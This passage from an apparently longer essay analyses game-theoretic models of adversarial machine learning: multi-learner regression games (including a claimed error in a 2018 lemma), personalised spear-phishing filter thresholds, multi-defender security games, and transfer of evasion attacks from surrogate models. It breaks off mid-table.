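The factor (n + 1)/2 comes from how a learner's penalty changes when it adjusts its own weights. When everyone's weights are equal, the learner's overlap with itself contributes 4K(θᵀθ)θ to the rate of change, where K = β‖z − y‖²/λ², because this overlap contains the learner's weights twice. Its overlap with each of the other n − 1 learners contains its weights once and contributes 2K(θᵀθ)θ. The total is 2(n + 1)K(θᵀθ)θ, which is the rate at which the penalty in the formula above changes.

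Each learner can solve this problem from the shared training data and the values of n, β, λ and z, without communicating with the others or waiting for them to move. The calculation takes no longer with a thousand learners than with two, because n is only a number in the formula.

The game assumes that the learners share training data. The law firm and the hospital train on different mail, so their costs are not symmetric, and neither could work out the equilibrium without knowing something about the other's data. The assumption also rules out an equilibrium of the approximate game in which the learners' models are perpendicular, because learners with the same data and the same costs end up with the same model. Tong and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that real learners often use similar training data, which is more plausible for antivirus companies than for a law firm and a hospital.

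### Why independent learners protect too little

In the approximate game, a learner protects itself by using smaller weights, so that changes to a file have less effect on its rating. Take a case with one feature, where x lists its values across all the files. Suppose the true ratings are equal to these values, so that y = x, and suppose that ‖x‖² = 100 and K = 10. Without an attacker, the best weight is 1. With n learners, the equilibrium weight minimises

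100(θ − 1)² + 10 × [(n + 1)/2] × θ⁴.

This gives a weight of about 0.87 for one learner and about 0.75 for five. Protection makes the ratings of untouched files less accurate. At a weight of 0.75, a file whose true rating is 8 gets a 6.

Now suppose the learners choose their weights together to minimise the sum of their costs. If they all use the same θ, each of them has n overlaps of θᵀθ, so the cost per learner is

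‖Xθ − y‖² + nK(θᵀθ)².

The factor of (n + 1)/2 has become n. With five learners, it rises from 3 to 5, and the best common weight falls to about 0.68. (This result follows from the paper's cost function, although its authors consider only independent learners.)

The difference is due to an externality. The overlap between the law firm and the hospital adds to both organisations' losses, so when the law firm reduces its weights, it lowers both losses but takes only its own into account. In equilibrium, each of n learners counts a share (n + 1)/(2n) of the benefit to all learners of protecting itself a little more. That share is 100% with one learner, 60% with five, and just over half with very many.

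The table shows what each of the five learners would pay, in the approximate game, if all of them used the same weight.

| How the five learners choose | Weight | Cost per learner |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation for attacks | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Each prepares as if it were the only learner | 0.87 | 30.2 |
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 22.0 |
| Jointly | 0.68 | 20.9 |

In this example, ignoring the other learners raises a learner's loss much more than failing to cooperate with them. A learner that uses the one-learner formula with the true λ trains a model for an attack on one learner but faces an attack designed for five. Switching to the equilibrium lowers each learner's loss by about 8, and switching from there to the joint solution lowers it by only about 1 more.

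The joint solution is also hard to sustain. Suppose all five organisations agree on a weight of 0.68. If the law firm quietly raises its own weight to 0.77, its cost falls by about 1.1, while the combined cost of the other four rises by about 2.3. The firm therefore has a reason to break the agreement, even though doing so raises the group's total cost.

Economists call this free riding. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes total-effort systems from weakest-link ones, as do Florêncio and Herley. The 2018 game is closer to a total-effort system, because each learner's penalty includes every other learner's weights. But another learner's effort counts for more if its model is similar, and doesn't count at all if its model is perpendicular.

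Research on other kinds of security has found similar problems. *Interdependent security games* are models in which one organisation's precautions affect the risks of others. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) describes the usual result as under-investment by users who rely on the efforts of others. Kunreuther and Heal, in *Interdependent Security*, use the example of airlines that check baggage for bombs. An airline has much less reason to pay for checks if it believes that other airlines won't.

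In the regression game, unlike the airline example, a learner has more reason to protect itself when the others are careless, because their carelessness attracts a stronger attack. If the other four learners take no precautions and keep a weight of 1, the law firm's best weight is about 0.67, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium. The organisations are therefore less likely to all abandon protection than in the airline example, but each one protects itself less when the others do more.

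In the approximate game, the joint solution gives every learner the same model, even though overlap between the models makes the attack stronger. The total loss is a convex function of all the weights, so it never rises when learners with different models all switch to the group's average. When all learners have the same data, making their models different adds more loss through lower accuracy than it removes by reducing overlap. This result may not hold for learners with different data, whose best models differ anyway.

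The side effects are also more complicated in the exact game. When one of the five learners in the earlier example halved its weight, the attacker raised x′ from 1.33 to 1.52. The true rating was presumably close to 8, so this helped the other four slightly. But suppose the attacker wants a rating of 16 instead of 0, as a seller might if the learners were rating the quality of his product. With five weights of 1, he raises the feature from 8 to 14.7. If one learner halves its weight, he raises it to 15.2, because he needs a higher value to bring that learner's rating toward 16, and this leaves the other four slightly worse off. The approximate game leaves out this effect, so its conclusion that independent learners protect too little may not hold for every target.

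Even if smaller weights do help everyone, no learner has a reason to choose the joint solution on its own, although each could compute it by putting n into the formula where the equilibrium has (n + 1)/2. Kunreuther and Heal suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through bodies such as industry associations. A large provider can also solve part of the problem without any of these. If one company ran the filters of all five organisations and cared equally about each of them, it would choose the weight of 0.68 in its own interest, because it would take into account the harm that each customer's filter does to the others.

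## What the proofs and experiments of the 2018 game support

The equilibrium weights in the examples above come from the approximate game. They help a real learner only if the approximate cost rises and falls roughly as the true cost does. Tong and colleagues support the approximation with a proof that the true cost never exceeds the approximate cost plus a constant. One step of that proof is wrong, and the mistake affects which way a learner should adjust its weights.

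### The missing term

Take a single learner. Let a be its error on untouched files, Xθ − y. Let t be θᵀθ/λ, which is large when files are cheap to change, and let b be t(z − y). The learner's error on altered files is then

(a + b) / (1 + t).

*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the one-learner game and starts from the same formula.

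Lemma 3 of the 2018 paper puts the squared error at no more than ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². The proof begins by removing the division by 1 + t, which is safe because it can only make the error larger. It then treats the square of a sum as if it were at most the sum of the squares. In fact

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2aᵀb,

and the last term can be positive. If a is 3 and b is 4, the left side is 49, while the squares add up to only 25.

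Readers can check the lemma with a calculator. Suppose a file has one feature, x = 1, and a true rating of 1. The learner's weight is 1.2, the attacker's target is 3 and λ is 10.

- The attacker changes the feature to (10 × 1 + 3 × 1.2) / (10 + 1.2²), or about 1.189.
- The learner rates the altered file 1.2 × 1.189, or about 1.427.
- The squared error is 0.427², or about 0.182.
- The lemma's upper limit is (1.2 − 1)² + (2²/10²) × 1.2⁴, or about 0.123.

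The true loss is almost 50% larger than its supposed maximum. The version Tong and colleagues published in the conference proceedings contains the same step, and the conference's page for the paper lists no correction.

The results about the approximate game don't depend on the lemma. That game still has exactly one equilibrium, and the formula for it is right. The theorem linking the approximate game to the true game may also hold, because it includes a constant, ε, whose size Tong and colleagues don't calculate. The game restricts the weights to a bounded range, so a large enough ε can cover the missing term. In the example, if the weight can be anything from 0 to 2, ε has to be at least 0.16, which is more than the 0.123 it would be added to.

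This kind of bound gives little information, however, because over a bounded range of weights, any continuous cost becomes an upper bound on any other once you add a large enough constant to it. Tong and colleagues then drop the constant, ε, since it doesn't change which weights minimise the upper bound. But the gap between the upper bound and the true cost does change with the weights, so the weights that minimise the bound may be a poor choice for the true cost.

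### Which way to move the weights

The missing term 2aᵀb is the only one that depends on the direction of the attack. The penalty in the approximate game contains ‖z − y‖², which is the same whether the attacker wants to raise a rating by 8 or lower it by 8.

In this example, one learner rates one file with a feature of 8 and a true rating of 8. The attacker wants a rating of 0, λ is 10, and half of such files are altered versions. The table shows the effect by comparing three weights, using the true cost.

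| Weight | Rating of untouched file | Rating of altered file | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no preparation) | 8.00 | 7.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 (approximate game) | 7.92 | 7.21 | 0.31 |
| 1.04 (best) | 8.32 | 7.51 | 0.17 |

The approximate game's solution is a slightly smaller weight, 0.99, which is worse for the learner than leaving the weight unchanged. A larger weight would be better because the attack lowers the rating and a larger weight partly offsets this. If the attacker wants a rating of 16 instead, the approximate game's solution is still 0.99. The best weight is then about 0.95, so reducing the weight is correct, but the reduction is too small.

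In malware detection, the attacker usually tries to lower ratings. The problem also remains when attacks are weak. The missing term shrinks in proportion to 1/λ and the penalty in proportion to 1/λ², so the missing term becomes the larger of the two as λ grows, unless the model fits untouched files perfectly.

The approximation is also wrong when the attacker faces little penalty for altering files, because it overstates the learners' error. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five identical learners have weight vectors of length 1 and make no errors on untouched files. The attack moves their ratings 91% of the way to the target, so the squared error on altered files is 0.83 × ‖z − y‖². The approximate game gives 20 × ‖z − y‖², but the true error cannot exceed ‖z − y‖², because this attacker never moves a rating past his target.

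These examples have either one feature or perfectly accurate learners, and the method may work better on real data. But the proof doesn't show that the equilibrium weights protect anyone, so any evidence that they do has to come from the experiments.

### A ridge regression under another name

In another theoretical argument, Tong and colleagues claim that the equilibrium model also solves a robust regression problem, in which the learner chooses the weights that do best under the worst data disturbance in a given set.

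The proof of Theorem 6 makes the same mistake. In the calculator example, the learner's own error is 0.2 and the largest error a disturbance in the set can add is 0.288. In the worst case these add up to 0.488, a squared error of 0.238, but the theorem gives 0.123. The disturbance that the proof presents as the worst cancels part of the learner's error and leaves a squared error of about 0.008.

The set of disturbances is unusual too, because its size depends on the learner's weights. A learner that chooses smaller weights faces a smaller set. In the worst-case guarantee discussed earlier, the set of possible changes is fixed before the learner chooses its weights.

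A related claim does hold, and it helps in reading the experiments. Ridge regression is a standard method that minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + ρθᵀθ,

where a larger ρ pushes the weights closer to zero. In the equilibrium formula the penalty is c(θᵀθ)² instead, where c stands for β(n + 1)‖z − y‖² / (2λ²).

The ridge penalty has gradient 2ρθ and the equilibrium penalty has gradient 4c(θᵀθ)θ. Both point in the direction of θ, and they are equal if ρ = 2cθᵀθ. So every equilibrium model is the ridge model for some value of ρ, as long as both methods use the same features and treat any constant term alike. In the earlier example with five learners, c was 30 and the equilibrium weight was about 0.75, which ridge regression also gives when ρ is about 34.

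Tong and colleagues cite a proof that ridge regression is robust to disturbances up to some limit. The equilibrium model is therefore also robust up to some limit, though not the one in their theorem.

### The three experiments

The experiments tested the method on three datasets, always with five learners. Of these, only the PDF files resemble a generic attack.

| | Wines | Houses | PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|
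| Items | 1,599 | 506 | 6,000, sampled from 18,658 |
| Features | 11 | 13 | 10, computed from 135 |
| Learner predicts | quality, 0 to 10 | median price | maliciousness, 0 to 10 |
| Average (standard deviation) | 5.64 (0.81) | 22.53 (9.20) | 5.56 (2.66) |
| Attacker's target | 4.05 higher, up to 10 | 18.40 higher | 5.32 lower, for malicious files only |

They compared the equilibrium model with ordinary least squares, ridge regression and lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. They chose the penalties for ridge and lasso by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. In each of 50 runs, they trained the models on a random half of the data, and a simulated attacker then saw the models and altered the other half by the best-response formula. They averaged the results over all the runs.

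When the learners knew β, λ and z, the equilibrium model had the lowest error on all three datasets in most conditions. The clearest exception was the PDF data with no attacks (β = 0), where lasso did better, as one would expect. Tong and colleagues show the errors only in charts.

Tong and colleagues also tested learners with wrong estimates of λ and β. In the main wine test, the learners assumed that λ was 0.5 and β was 0.8, while the true values varied. The equilibrium model did better than the other methods throughout. On the housing data, with assumed values of 0.1 and 0.3, it did at least as well as the others except when there were no attacks. On the PDF files, learners that overestimated the attacker's strength did better than those that underestimated it, so they recommend assuming a stronger attacker when in doubt.

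It's less clear how far off the learners' assumed target was. In the published version, Tong and colleagues set the assumed target for the wines at the true score plus some amount t, but in the preprint they set it at t itself. They also describe the house test this way in the preprint, with t between 18.4 and 27.6, and call it an overestimate. This may only be a slip in the notation, but if they ran the test as described, the assumed targets were close to the average price of 22.53 and greatly underestimated the attack.

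On the housing data, ridge and lasso did worse than ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, when attacks were common. This surprised Tong and colleagues, who explain that a penalty protects the learner only if it is strong enough for the attack. Cross-validation on clean data does not test for that strength. The equilibrium model is also a ridge model, so its advantage over the ridge model in the experiments comes from a different value of ρ, chosen with the attack in mind.

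### What the PDF scores measure

A program called mimicus produced the 135 features of each PDF file, and another program, peepdf, produced the scores. The experiment therefore measures how well a learner can predict peepdf's score for a file after someone has altered it. If peepdf gives a harmless file a high score, a learner that predicts the same score counts as accurate.

Tong and colleagues reduced the 135 features to ten principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original features, and the attacker changes those ten numbers directly instead of altering files. To carry out the attack, someone would have to find 135 feature values that produce the new components, then build a PDF file with those features that still opens and still causes harm. Such a file may not exist. The squared distance between two sets of components may also have little to do with the work of turning one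 file into another.

The error measure leaves out an organisation's most important decision, whether to block the file. A malicious file whose rating falls from 9 to 7 adds to the error even if every organisation would still block it. A smaller change adds less, even if it takes another file just under the blocking threshold.

The attacker in these tests also behaves as the game assumes, as the simulated spammer did in 2004. The learners may be wrong about how strong he is or what he wants, but not about how he chooses his attack. For example, he never runs out of time or tests his file against only two of the five learners.

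### The missing baseline

None of the three alternatives models an attacker. The equilibrium model assumes both that an attack will come and that it will be aimed at five learners, so the experiments can't show how much each assumption helps. In the invented example, preparing for an attacker at all reduced the cost from 50.0 to 30.2, about 70% of the total gain, and taking the other four learners into account reduced it to 22.0. Real data could divide the gain quite differently.

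Judging by the formula, the number of learners probably made little difference to these results. It affects only c, and going from five learners to one divides c by 3, which has the same effect as multiplying the assumed λ by √3, or about 1.73. So a learner that assumes λ = 0.5 and ignores the other four trains the same model as one that counts all five and assumes λ = 0.87. For the wines, Tong and colleagues report consistent results with assumed values of 0.5 and 1.5. Since 0.87 lies between them, the one-learner version would presumably also have beaten ordinary, ridge and lasso regression.

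The five learners are also identical, because each method gives all of them the same model. The simulations would therefore have produced the same results with one learner and an attacker with a fifth of the λ. They don't test what happens when a law firm and a hospital have different filters and one attack has to get past both.

A better experiment would always use a file prepared against all five models and change only what the learners assume when they train. In the first condition they would expect no attacker, in the second each would expect an attacker who targets it alone, and in the third each would expect one who targets all five. Comparing the first two conditions would show the value of modelling an attacker, and comparing the last two would show the value of accounting for the other learners.

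The learners in the last two conditions should use the same method, or the comparison would also reflect errors in the approximation. Ideally, the comparison would be run once with the approximate formula, setting n to 1 and then to 5, and once with the exact costs. It should also include a ridge model tuned on simulated attacks, because that might do as well as either with no game theory beyond the attacker's best response. The experiment should then give the learners different training data and vary their number. It should also let one learner change its method while the others keep theirs, since a real organisation controls only its own filter.

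### Later work returned to one learner

Part of this experiment is now much easier to run. *Optimal learning from verified training data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) gave the first method for finding the best weights in the one-learner game with squared errors, according to the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues. In its simplest form, Wang and colleagues' method ran up to 20,000 times as fast. It works with the exact cost, so it doesn't need Lemma 3, but like the later solvers it covers only β = 1.

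Wang and colleagues cite the 2018 game as earlier work but return to a single learner. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues does the same, comparing four algorithms for the same game on the same 1,599 wines and a set of 372 buildings with 107 features. On the wines, the four algorithms' results agree to within about five parts in a billion, so the difference between them is speed. Wei and colleagues also used a single learner in 2026.

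*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) contains another part of the missing experiment. It also uses wine data, and compares a ridge regression that ignores the attacker with a learner that plays the equilibrium of a game against the attacker. The attacker sees the weights and alters the test data. Because there is only one learner, the comparison tests whether it helps to model an attacker, but not whether it helps to account for the other learners under attack.

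No published experiment seems to include all three conditions. The wine data are public and the one-learner solvers are fast, so running one would take little work.

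## Spear-phishing filters set by many independent users

In the 2018 game, every learner receives the same file, so the attacker never has to choose a victim. Spear phishing is malicious email written for particular people, often using personal details such as who their boss is. Its senders have to choose their victims, because sending it to everyone would reveal the attack. One user's filter can therefore also affect other users by leading the attacker to target them instead.

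### One organisation with a threshold for each user

Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, start with a single organisation. It already has a trained filter that scores each message, and it only has to decide how high a score to let through to each user. Let fᵢ be the miss rate for user i, the share of malicious mail that gets through, and let FP(fᵢ) be the share of legitimate mail that the filter then blocks. Each user also has three amounts attached:

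- Lᵢ is the expected damage if the filter lets through all the targeted mail an attacker sends to this user. It combines how often such attacks come, how likely the user is to fall for one, and what that would cost.
- Nᵢ is the expected damage if all the non-targeted malicious mail gets through.
- Cᵢ is the loss if the filter blocks all the user's legitimate mail.

The attacker sees the thresholds and sends his mail to at most A users. The organisation's loss is

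Σ (over the users he targets) fᵢLᵢ + Σ (over all users) [fᵢNᵢ + FP(fᵢ)Cᵢ].

The first sum is also the attacker's gain, so he picks the A users with the highest fᵢLᵢ.

If the organisation knew that user i was a target, it would choose the miss rate tᵢ that minimises f(Lᵢ + Nᵢ) + FP(f)Cᵢ. If it knew that the attacker would not target the user, it would choose the higher rate sᵢ that minimises fNᵢ + FP(f)Cᵢ. But these choices can change which users the attacker targets.

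Suppose a law firm has an accountant with L = 10 and a receptionist with L = 5. Both have N = 2 and C = 10, and the attacker will target one of them. Let FP(f) be (1 − f)², which describes a much worse filter than real ones but makes the arithmetic easy. The accountant's t is 0.4 and the receptionist's s is 0.9. But with those miss rates the attacker would gain 4 from the accountant and 4.5 from the receptionist, so he would attack the receptionist.

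Laszka and colleagues prove that the best thresholds depend on a common value, g. A target gets a miss rate of tᵢ or g/Lᵢ, whichever is higher, and everyone else gets sᵢ or g/Lᵢ, whichever is lower. The organisation therefore loosens some targets' filters and tightens some other users' filters until the attacker would gain the same amount, g, from each of these users. To find g, the organisation tries different values. For each value, it calculates how much more it would lose from each user if they were targeted than if they were not, and leaves the A users with the smallest difference as the targets.

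In the example, g is 4.4. The table compares the result with two simpler policies.

| Policy | Accountant's miss rate | Receptionist's miss rate | Attacker chooses | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold for both | 0.65 | 0.65 | accountant | 11.55 |
| Strict for the accountant only | 0.40 | 0.90 | receptionist | 10.80 |
| Optimal | 0.44 | 0.88 | either | 10.32 |

### The tests with 31 users

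Laszka and colleagues trained naive Bayes filters on two public email collections to get realistic trade-offs between missing malicious mail and blocking legitimate mail. One was a set of 4,601 emails from the UCI repository, each described by 57 features. The other came from the company Enron and had 12,000 emails for training and 1,500 for testing, each described by 500 features.

The 31 users were simulated, with values of L from 0.5 to 5.5. Each step up the scale had about half as many users as the one below, like the levels of a company. L and C were about ten times N. The attacker always played his best response, and the number of users he could target varied between tests.

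The personalised thresholds led to lower losses than either of two uniform thresholds in every case. One uniform threshold assumed that the attacker picks users at random, and the other that he picks those with the highest L. The advantage didn't shrink as the attacker targeted more users, and it was larger in relative terms on the Enron mail.

But neither comparison shows how much it helps to anticipate the attacker. If everyone has the same miss rate, the users with the highest fL are those with the highest L, so the second uniform threshold is the best one against this attacker. The tests show only that 31 thresholds do better than one. A fairer comparison would have been with the policy in the middle row of the table, which gives each user a separate threshold but doesn't allow for the attacker changing his mind. In the invented example, that policy accounts for 0.75 of the total improvement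 of 1.23.

The model also uses the same miss rate for both kinds of malicious mail. A message carefully written for one accountant is probably harder to catch than bulk spam, so a threshold based on ordinary mail may let through more spear phishing than the organisation expects.

### When every user chooses alone

Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, model users who each set their own filter threshold and care only about their own losses. They find that an equilibrium always exists if the users and the attacker move at the same time, but may not exist if the users commit first and the attacker then responds. Either kind of equilibrium, when it exists, is unique and best for the group.

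That last result is surprising because independent learners in the 2018 game protected themselves too little. The losses from the 2015 paper are enough to explain it, although this explanation may differ from the 2016 proofs. In this example, the law firm as a whole has the accountant's numbers and the hospital has the receptionist's, and each has its own filter.

Suppose the law firm and the hospital commit first, at miss rates of 0.44 and 0.88. The attacker would gain 4.4 from either. If he picks the law firm, it loses about 8.4. By cutting its miss rate to 0.43, the firm sends him to the hospital and reduces its own loss to about 4.1. The hospital can send him back by cutting its rate to 0.85, which reduces its loss from about 6.3 to 1.9. They keep cutting in turn until the hospital would have to go below about 0.28. At that point the hospital does better to accept the attack and raise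 its rate to 0.65. The law firm then raises its rate to just under 0.325, the hospital cuts its own enough to send the attacker back, and the cycle repeats.

An equilibrium does exist if one victim is worth far more than the other. With L = 1 for the hospital, the law firm would need a miss rate below 0.09 to get rid of the attacker. It would then lose about 8.46 through blocked mail and ordinary spam, compared with 8.40 if it keeps its miss rate at 0.4 and accepts the attack, so it has no reason to change. With L = 2 for the hospital, getting rid of the attacker is worthwhile for the law firm, and the equilibrium disappears.

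If the attacker has to choose a target without seeing the thresholds, neither the law firm nor the hospital can send him elsewhere by cutting its miss rate, so they have no reason to race. In equilibrium he picks the law firm 92% of the time and the hospital 8% of the time, and they choose miss rates of 0.44 and 0.88 respectively. A single organisation setting both filters would have chosen the same rates.

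To see why, let pᵢ be the probability that the attacker targets victim i. The group's total loss is

Σ pᵢfᵢLᵢ + Σ [fᵢNᵢ + FP(fᵢ)Cᵢ].

Each miss rate appears only in its owner's terms, so for given probabilities, victims who each minimise their own loss also minimise the total. The attacker can change only the left-hand sum, which is his gain, so in maximising it he also maximises the total. The victims therefore act as one player in a zero-sum game against him. This game has an equilibrium if FP is convex and the attacker can choose at random, and in equilibrium the victims' miss rates minimise the worst-case total. An organisation that moved first and controlled every filter would also minimise the worst-case total. If FP is strictly convex, only one set of miss rates does this.

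The argument also covers the cases where an equilibrium exists with the victims moving first. The attacker's targets must then be at tᵢ and everyone else at sᵢ, because at a tie some victim would undercut. Those miss rates are best responses in the simultaneous game as well. (The 2015 paper says that an equilibrium of this form in the simultaneous game is not necessarily one when the defender moves first. For a single organisation with these losses, it always is.)

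The result depends on the attacker gaining exactly what the victims lose, an assumption Brückner and Scheffer objected to in earlier spam games. Suppose both victims are worth 10 to the attacker, but the hospital still loses only 5 from an attack. When they move at the same time, both victims choose a miss rate of about 0.73, and together they lose 9.24. A single organisation running both filters would set both miss rates at about 0.775, with the hospital's very slightly higher so that the attacker targets the hospital, where he does less harm. Its total loss would be 7.99. The hospital has no reason to accept this unless somebody compensates it.

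### One precaution with opposite effects

Suppose the law firm and the hospital again start with miss rates of 0.44 and 0.88, and the law firm cuts its rate to 0.35. An attacker who sees this and can make one targeted attack now gains 3.5 from the law firm and 4.4 from the hospital, so he attacks the hospital. The law firm is safer partly because the attack has moved to the hospital.

Suppose instead that the attacker is sending a generic attack that costs 8 to prepare and would reach both of them, with the same gains. Before the change it brought in 8.8, so it was worth sending. Afterwards it would bring in 7.9, less than it costs, so he doesn't send it. The hospital saves 4.4 without having done anything. In the 2018 game the attacker doesn't give up like this, but the side effect is usually still beneficial.

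The spear-phishing games can't show this second effect. They include generic mail, but Nᵢ is fixed regardless of anyone's filter. They also fix the number of targeted attacks, so a stricter filter can move attacks but not prevent them. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* gives the attackers' limited budget as the reason protecting one victim pushes attacks towards others. If choosing and researching victims is expensive enough, as Herley argues it often is, some of those attacks won't happen, and a stricter filter may do the other victims less harm than these games suggest.

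### The race not to be the easiest target

Airport police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used Stackelberg games to randomise their patrols. In those games, a single defender protects all the targets. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) divides the targets among n defenders who don't coordinate. In the simplest version, each defender has one target worth v and chooses the probability q of protecting it, at a cost of c × q. The attacker sees the probabilities and attacks the least protected target, breaking ties at random.

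If ten defenders with v = 4 and c = 1 all protect their targets half the time, each faces a one-in-ten chance of attack. Any of them could remove that risk by protecting very slightly more often than the rest. The same is true at every level below full protection, so the only equilibrium is for all ten to protect their targets all the time. Together they spend 10 to prevent a single loss of 4, so the group would do better with no protection at all.

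The price of anarchy is the ratio of the loss in equilibrium to the lowest possible loss. Here it is 10/4, or 2.5. In general it is nc/v when v is between c and nc, so it grows with the number of defenders. Full protection suits the group too, but only when a target is worth more than nc.

If v is less than c, full protection isn't worthwhile even for a defender who is certain to be attacked, and there is no equilibrium. Lou and colleagues instead look for the choices from which defenders would gain least by deviating. In that solution, everyone protects with probability v/c, which is still too much, because the defenders as a group would again be better off with no protection. The results are similar if each defender has several targets.

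This waste arises because the attacker can see the probabilities. If he had to choose without knowing them, each of the ten defenders would have an expected loss of 0.4, so none would pay 1 to prevent it, and the group would get its best outcome. This is the same zero-sum argument as in the filter game. Hiding miss rates from outsiders may therefore save everyone money, although a spammer with a test account could still estimate them.

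In a more general version, where targets can have any value when nobody attacks them, Lou and colleagues find that the price of anarchy usually stays below a constant. If each untouched target is worth 10, ten defenders end up with 90 in equilibrium but could have had 96. The ratio is only 1.07 because it now includes the value of the targets the attacker left alone. The group still wastes 6, as before, and each extra defender adds 1 to that.

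Defenders can also protect too little, for example if each uses a model made for one defender. Such models usually assume that when two targets are equally attractive, the attacker chooses the one the defender would prefer. This is harmless with one defender, who can break the tie by adjusting the protection slightly. But when two defenders make this assumption, each expects the attacker to go to the other. In an example from Lou and colleagues, neither defender buys any protection, even though it costs almost nothing and the attacker is certain to hit one of them. *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014) had already found that this assumption can lead to significant under-investment.

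### When one victim endangers the next

Attackers can use one victim to reach another, so an attack on the hospital can also harm the law firm, which the example so far has left out. Laszka and colleagues describe an attack on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which the attackers took over one employee's personal email account and used it to send an infected attachment to 16 colleagues, one of whom opened it.

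Lou and colleagues represent such links as a network in which a successful attack spreads from each target to its neighbours with some probability. A defender's protection still pushes the attacker towards others, but it now also makes that defender less likely to pass an attack on. They couldn't solve this version with formulas, so they approximated its equilibria by computer, with up to 64 defenders, on artificial networks and on real power grids, whose parts belong to different operators.

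When attacks seldom spread, dividing the network among more defenders led to more over-protection. When attacks spread easily, a moderate number of defenders protected far too little, but a large number came close to the best outcome for the group. In that case, the two side effects presumably almost cancel out by luck. The journal version, *Multidefender Security Games* (2017), likewise concludes that the shape of the network and the probability of spread determine whether defenders invest too much or too little. *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2017) also models deliberate attacks on defenders whose risks are linked.

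Victims can also be linked by what they can access. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, by Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, extends the 2015 game to an attacker who wants one password or secret that several users can reach. Each email costs him something. He can see whether it arrived and tries again if the filter blocked it.

Suppose the secret is worth 100 to the attacker and each email costs him 1. A delivered email has a one-in-five chance of fooling the user, and a fooled user gives access half the time. A delivered email is then worth 10 on average, so the attacker targets this user only if the filter's miss rate is above 0.1. At a miss rate of 0.2, he needs five attempts on average to get an email through, but he keeps trying until one does, so his chance of getting the secret from this user is 10%, the same as with no filter.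 A stricter filter helps against this attacker only if it makes him give up on the user.

With two such users, the attacker gets the secret 19% of the time. If the filter makes him give up on one of them, that falls to 10%. He doesn't switch to the other user, because he was already willing to try both. In Zhao and colleagues' model, one organisation sets both thresholds. If two departments set them separately and shared the loss if the secret were stolen, each would count only its own part of the benefit, so they would probably protect the secret too little. All this assumes that the attacker can keep writing to the same person without anyone becoming suspicious. The 2015 game instead limits him to a few users because similar emails attract attention.

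## Attacks prepared on one model and used on others

In most of the games so far, the attacker sees the filters before he chooses his attack. A spammer who writes to thousands of organisations can't see most of their filters. He may have test accounts with a few large providers, as Storm's operators apparently did, but he has never seen the law firm's filter or the hospital's. He can still collect some mail, train his own filter, and prepare his message against it. Researchers call this filter a surrogate or substitute model. The attack helps him only if it transfers to the real filters.

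### Why different models make the same mistakes

Attacks can transfer between filters because a filter's weights come from counting words in past mail, and a lot of office mail is alike. "Regards" is probably more common in legitimate mail than in spam almost everywhere, so it is a good word at both the law firm and the hospital. Attacks can also transfer because filters share features. If both filters look up whole words in a list, neither has a weight for "pr1ze", and the misspelling works on both.

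An early mathematical explanation came from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, who tested it on models that are small by today's standards. Let v be the substitute's gradient, which for a linear scorer is its list of weights, and w the real filter's. The attacker can move an input by a distance ε, and he moves it directly against v. The real filter's score then falls by about

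ε × (length of w) × cos(angle between v and w).

The length of w measures how sensitive the real filter is to changes, whatever substitute the attacker uses. The cosine measures how well the substitute matches the real filter. This cosine is the overlap from the 2018 game, computed after scaling v and w to length 1.

Suppose the spammer's substitute is identical to the law firm's filter. Its weights for "prize", "click", "meeting", "regards" and "patient" are (3, 2, −2, −1, 0), and the hospital's are (3, 2, 0, −1, −2). The cosine between the two sets of weights is 14/18, so the attack should lower the hospital's score 78% as much as the law firm's. But that attack includes removing "prize" and "click", which the spammer needs. If he can only add words, only the last three weights count, and the cosine drops to 0.2. Two filters can therefore give similar weights to the words that indicate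 spam and still have quite different weaknesses that a spammer can use.

Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transfer less well when the substitute depends heavily on its particular training sample. A complicated model may learn accidental patterns, such as an odd word that appeared in one week's mail, and an attack that relies on such a pattern is unlikely to work on other models. Evasion attacks prepared on simpler substitutes usually transferred better, though they had to change the input more.

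In one test, the models distinguished handwritten eights from nines. The target was trained on 5,900 images and the substitute on 5,900 different ones, without using any of the target's predictions. Substitutes trained on only a fifth of their images worked about as well. A second test used Android apps, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any. The main findings were the same except for random forests, which combine many decision trees. These were easy to fool on the digits, because small changes to nearly every pixel were enough to change most of the trees' predictions, but much harder to fool on the apps, where the attacker could change only a few features.

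The attacker in these tests knows which features the target uses and has data much like the target's. A spammer can easily get ordinary English mail but would have more trouble getting mail that resembles a hospital's.

### A game in which nobody sees the other's choice

An attacker who relies on transfer usually prepares his attack after the learner has trained its model, but he sees nothing of that model until the finished attack reaches it. A Stackelberg follower has to see the leader's choice before acting, so Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat transfer as a simultaneous game with a Nash equilibrium. They use a Stackelberg game when the attacker knows the model's parameters or can query it, or when the learner reveals its choice.

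They study the choice between defended models, which are built to withstand small changes to their inputs, and undefended ones. The learner makes this choice for the target, and the attacker makes it for the substitute. They ran nine published attacks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models, 18 of them as substitutes. The table shows the share of images that the targets got wrong, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended substitute in the table is the one with medium robustness.

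| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
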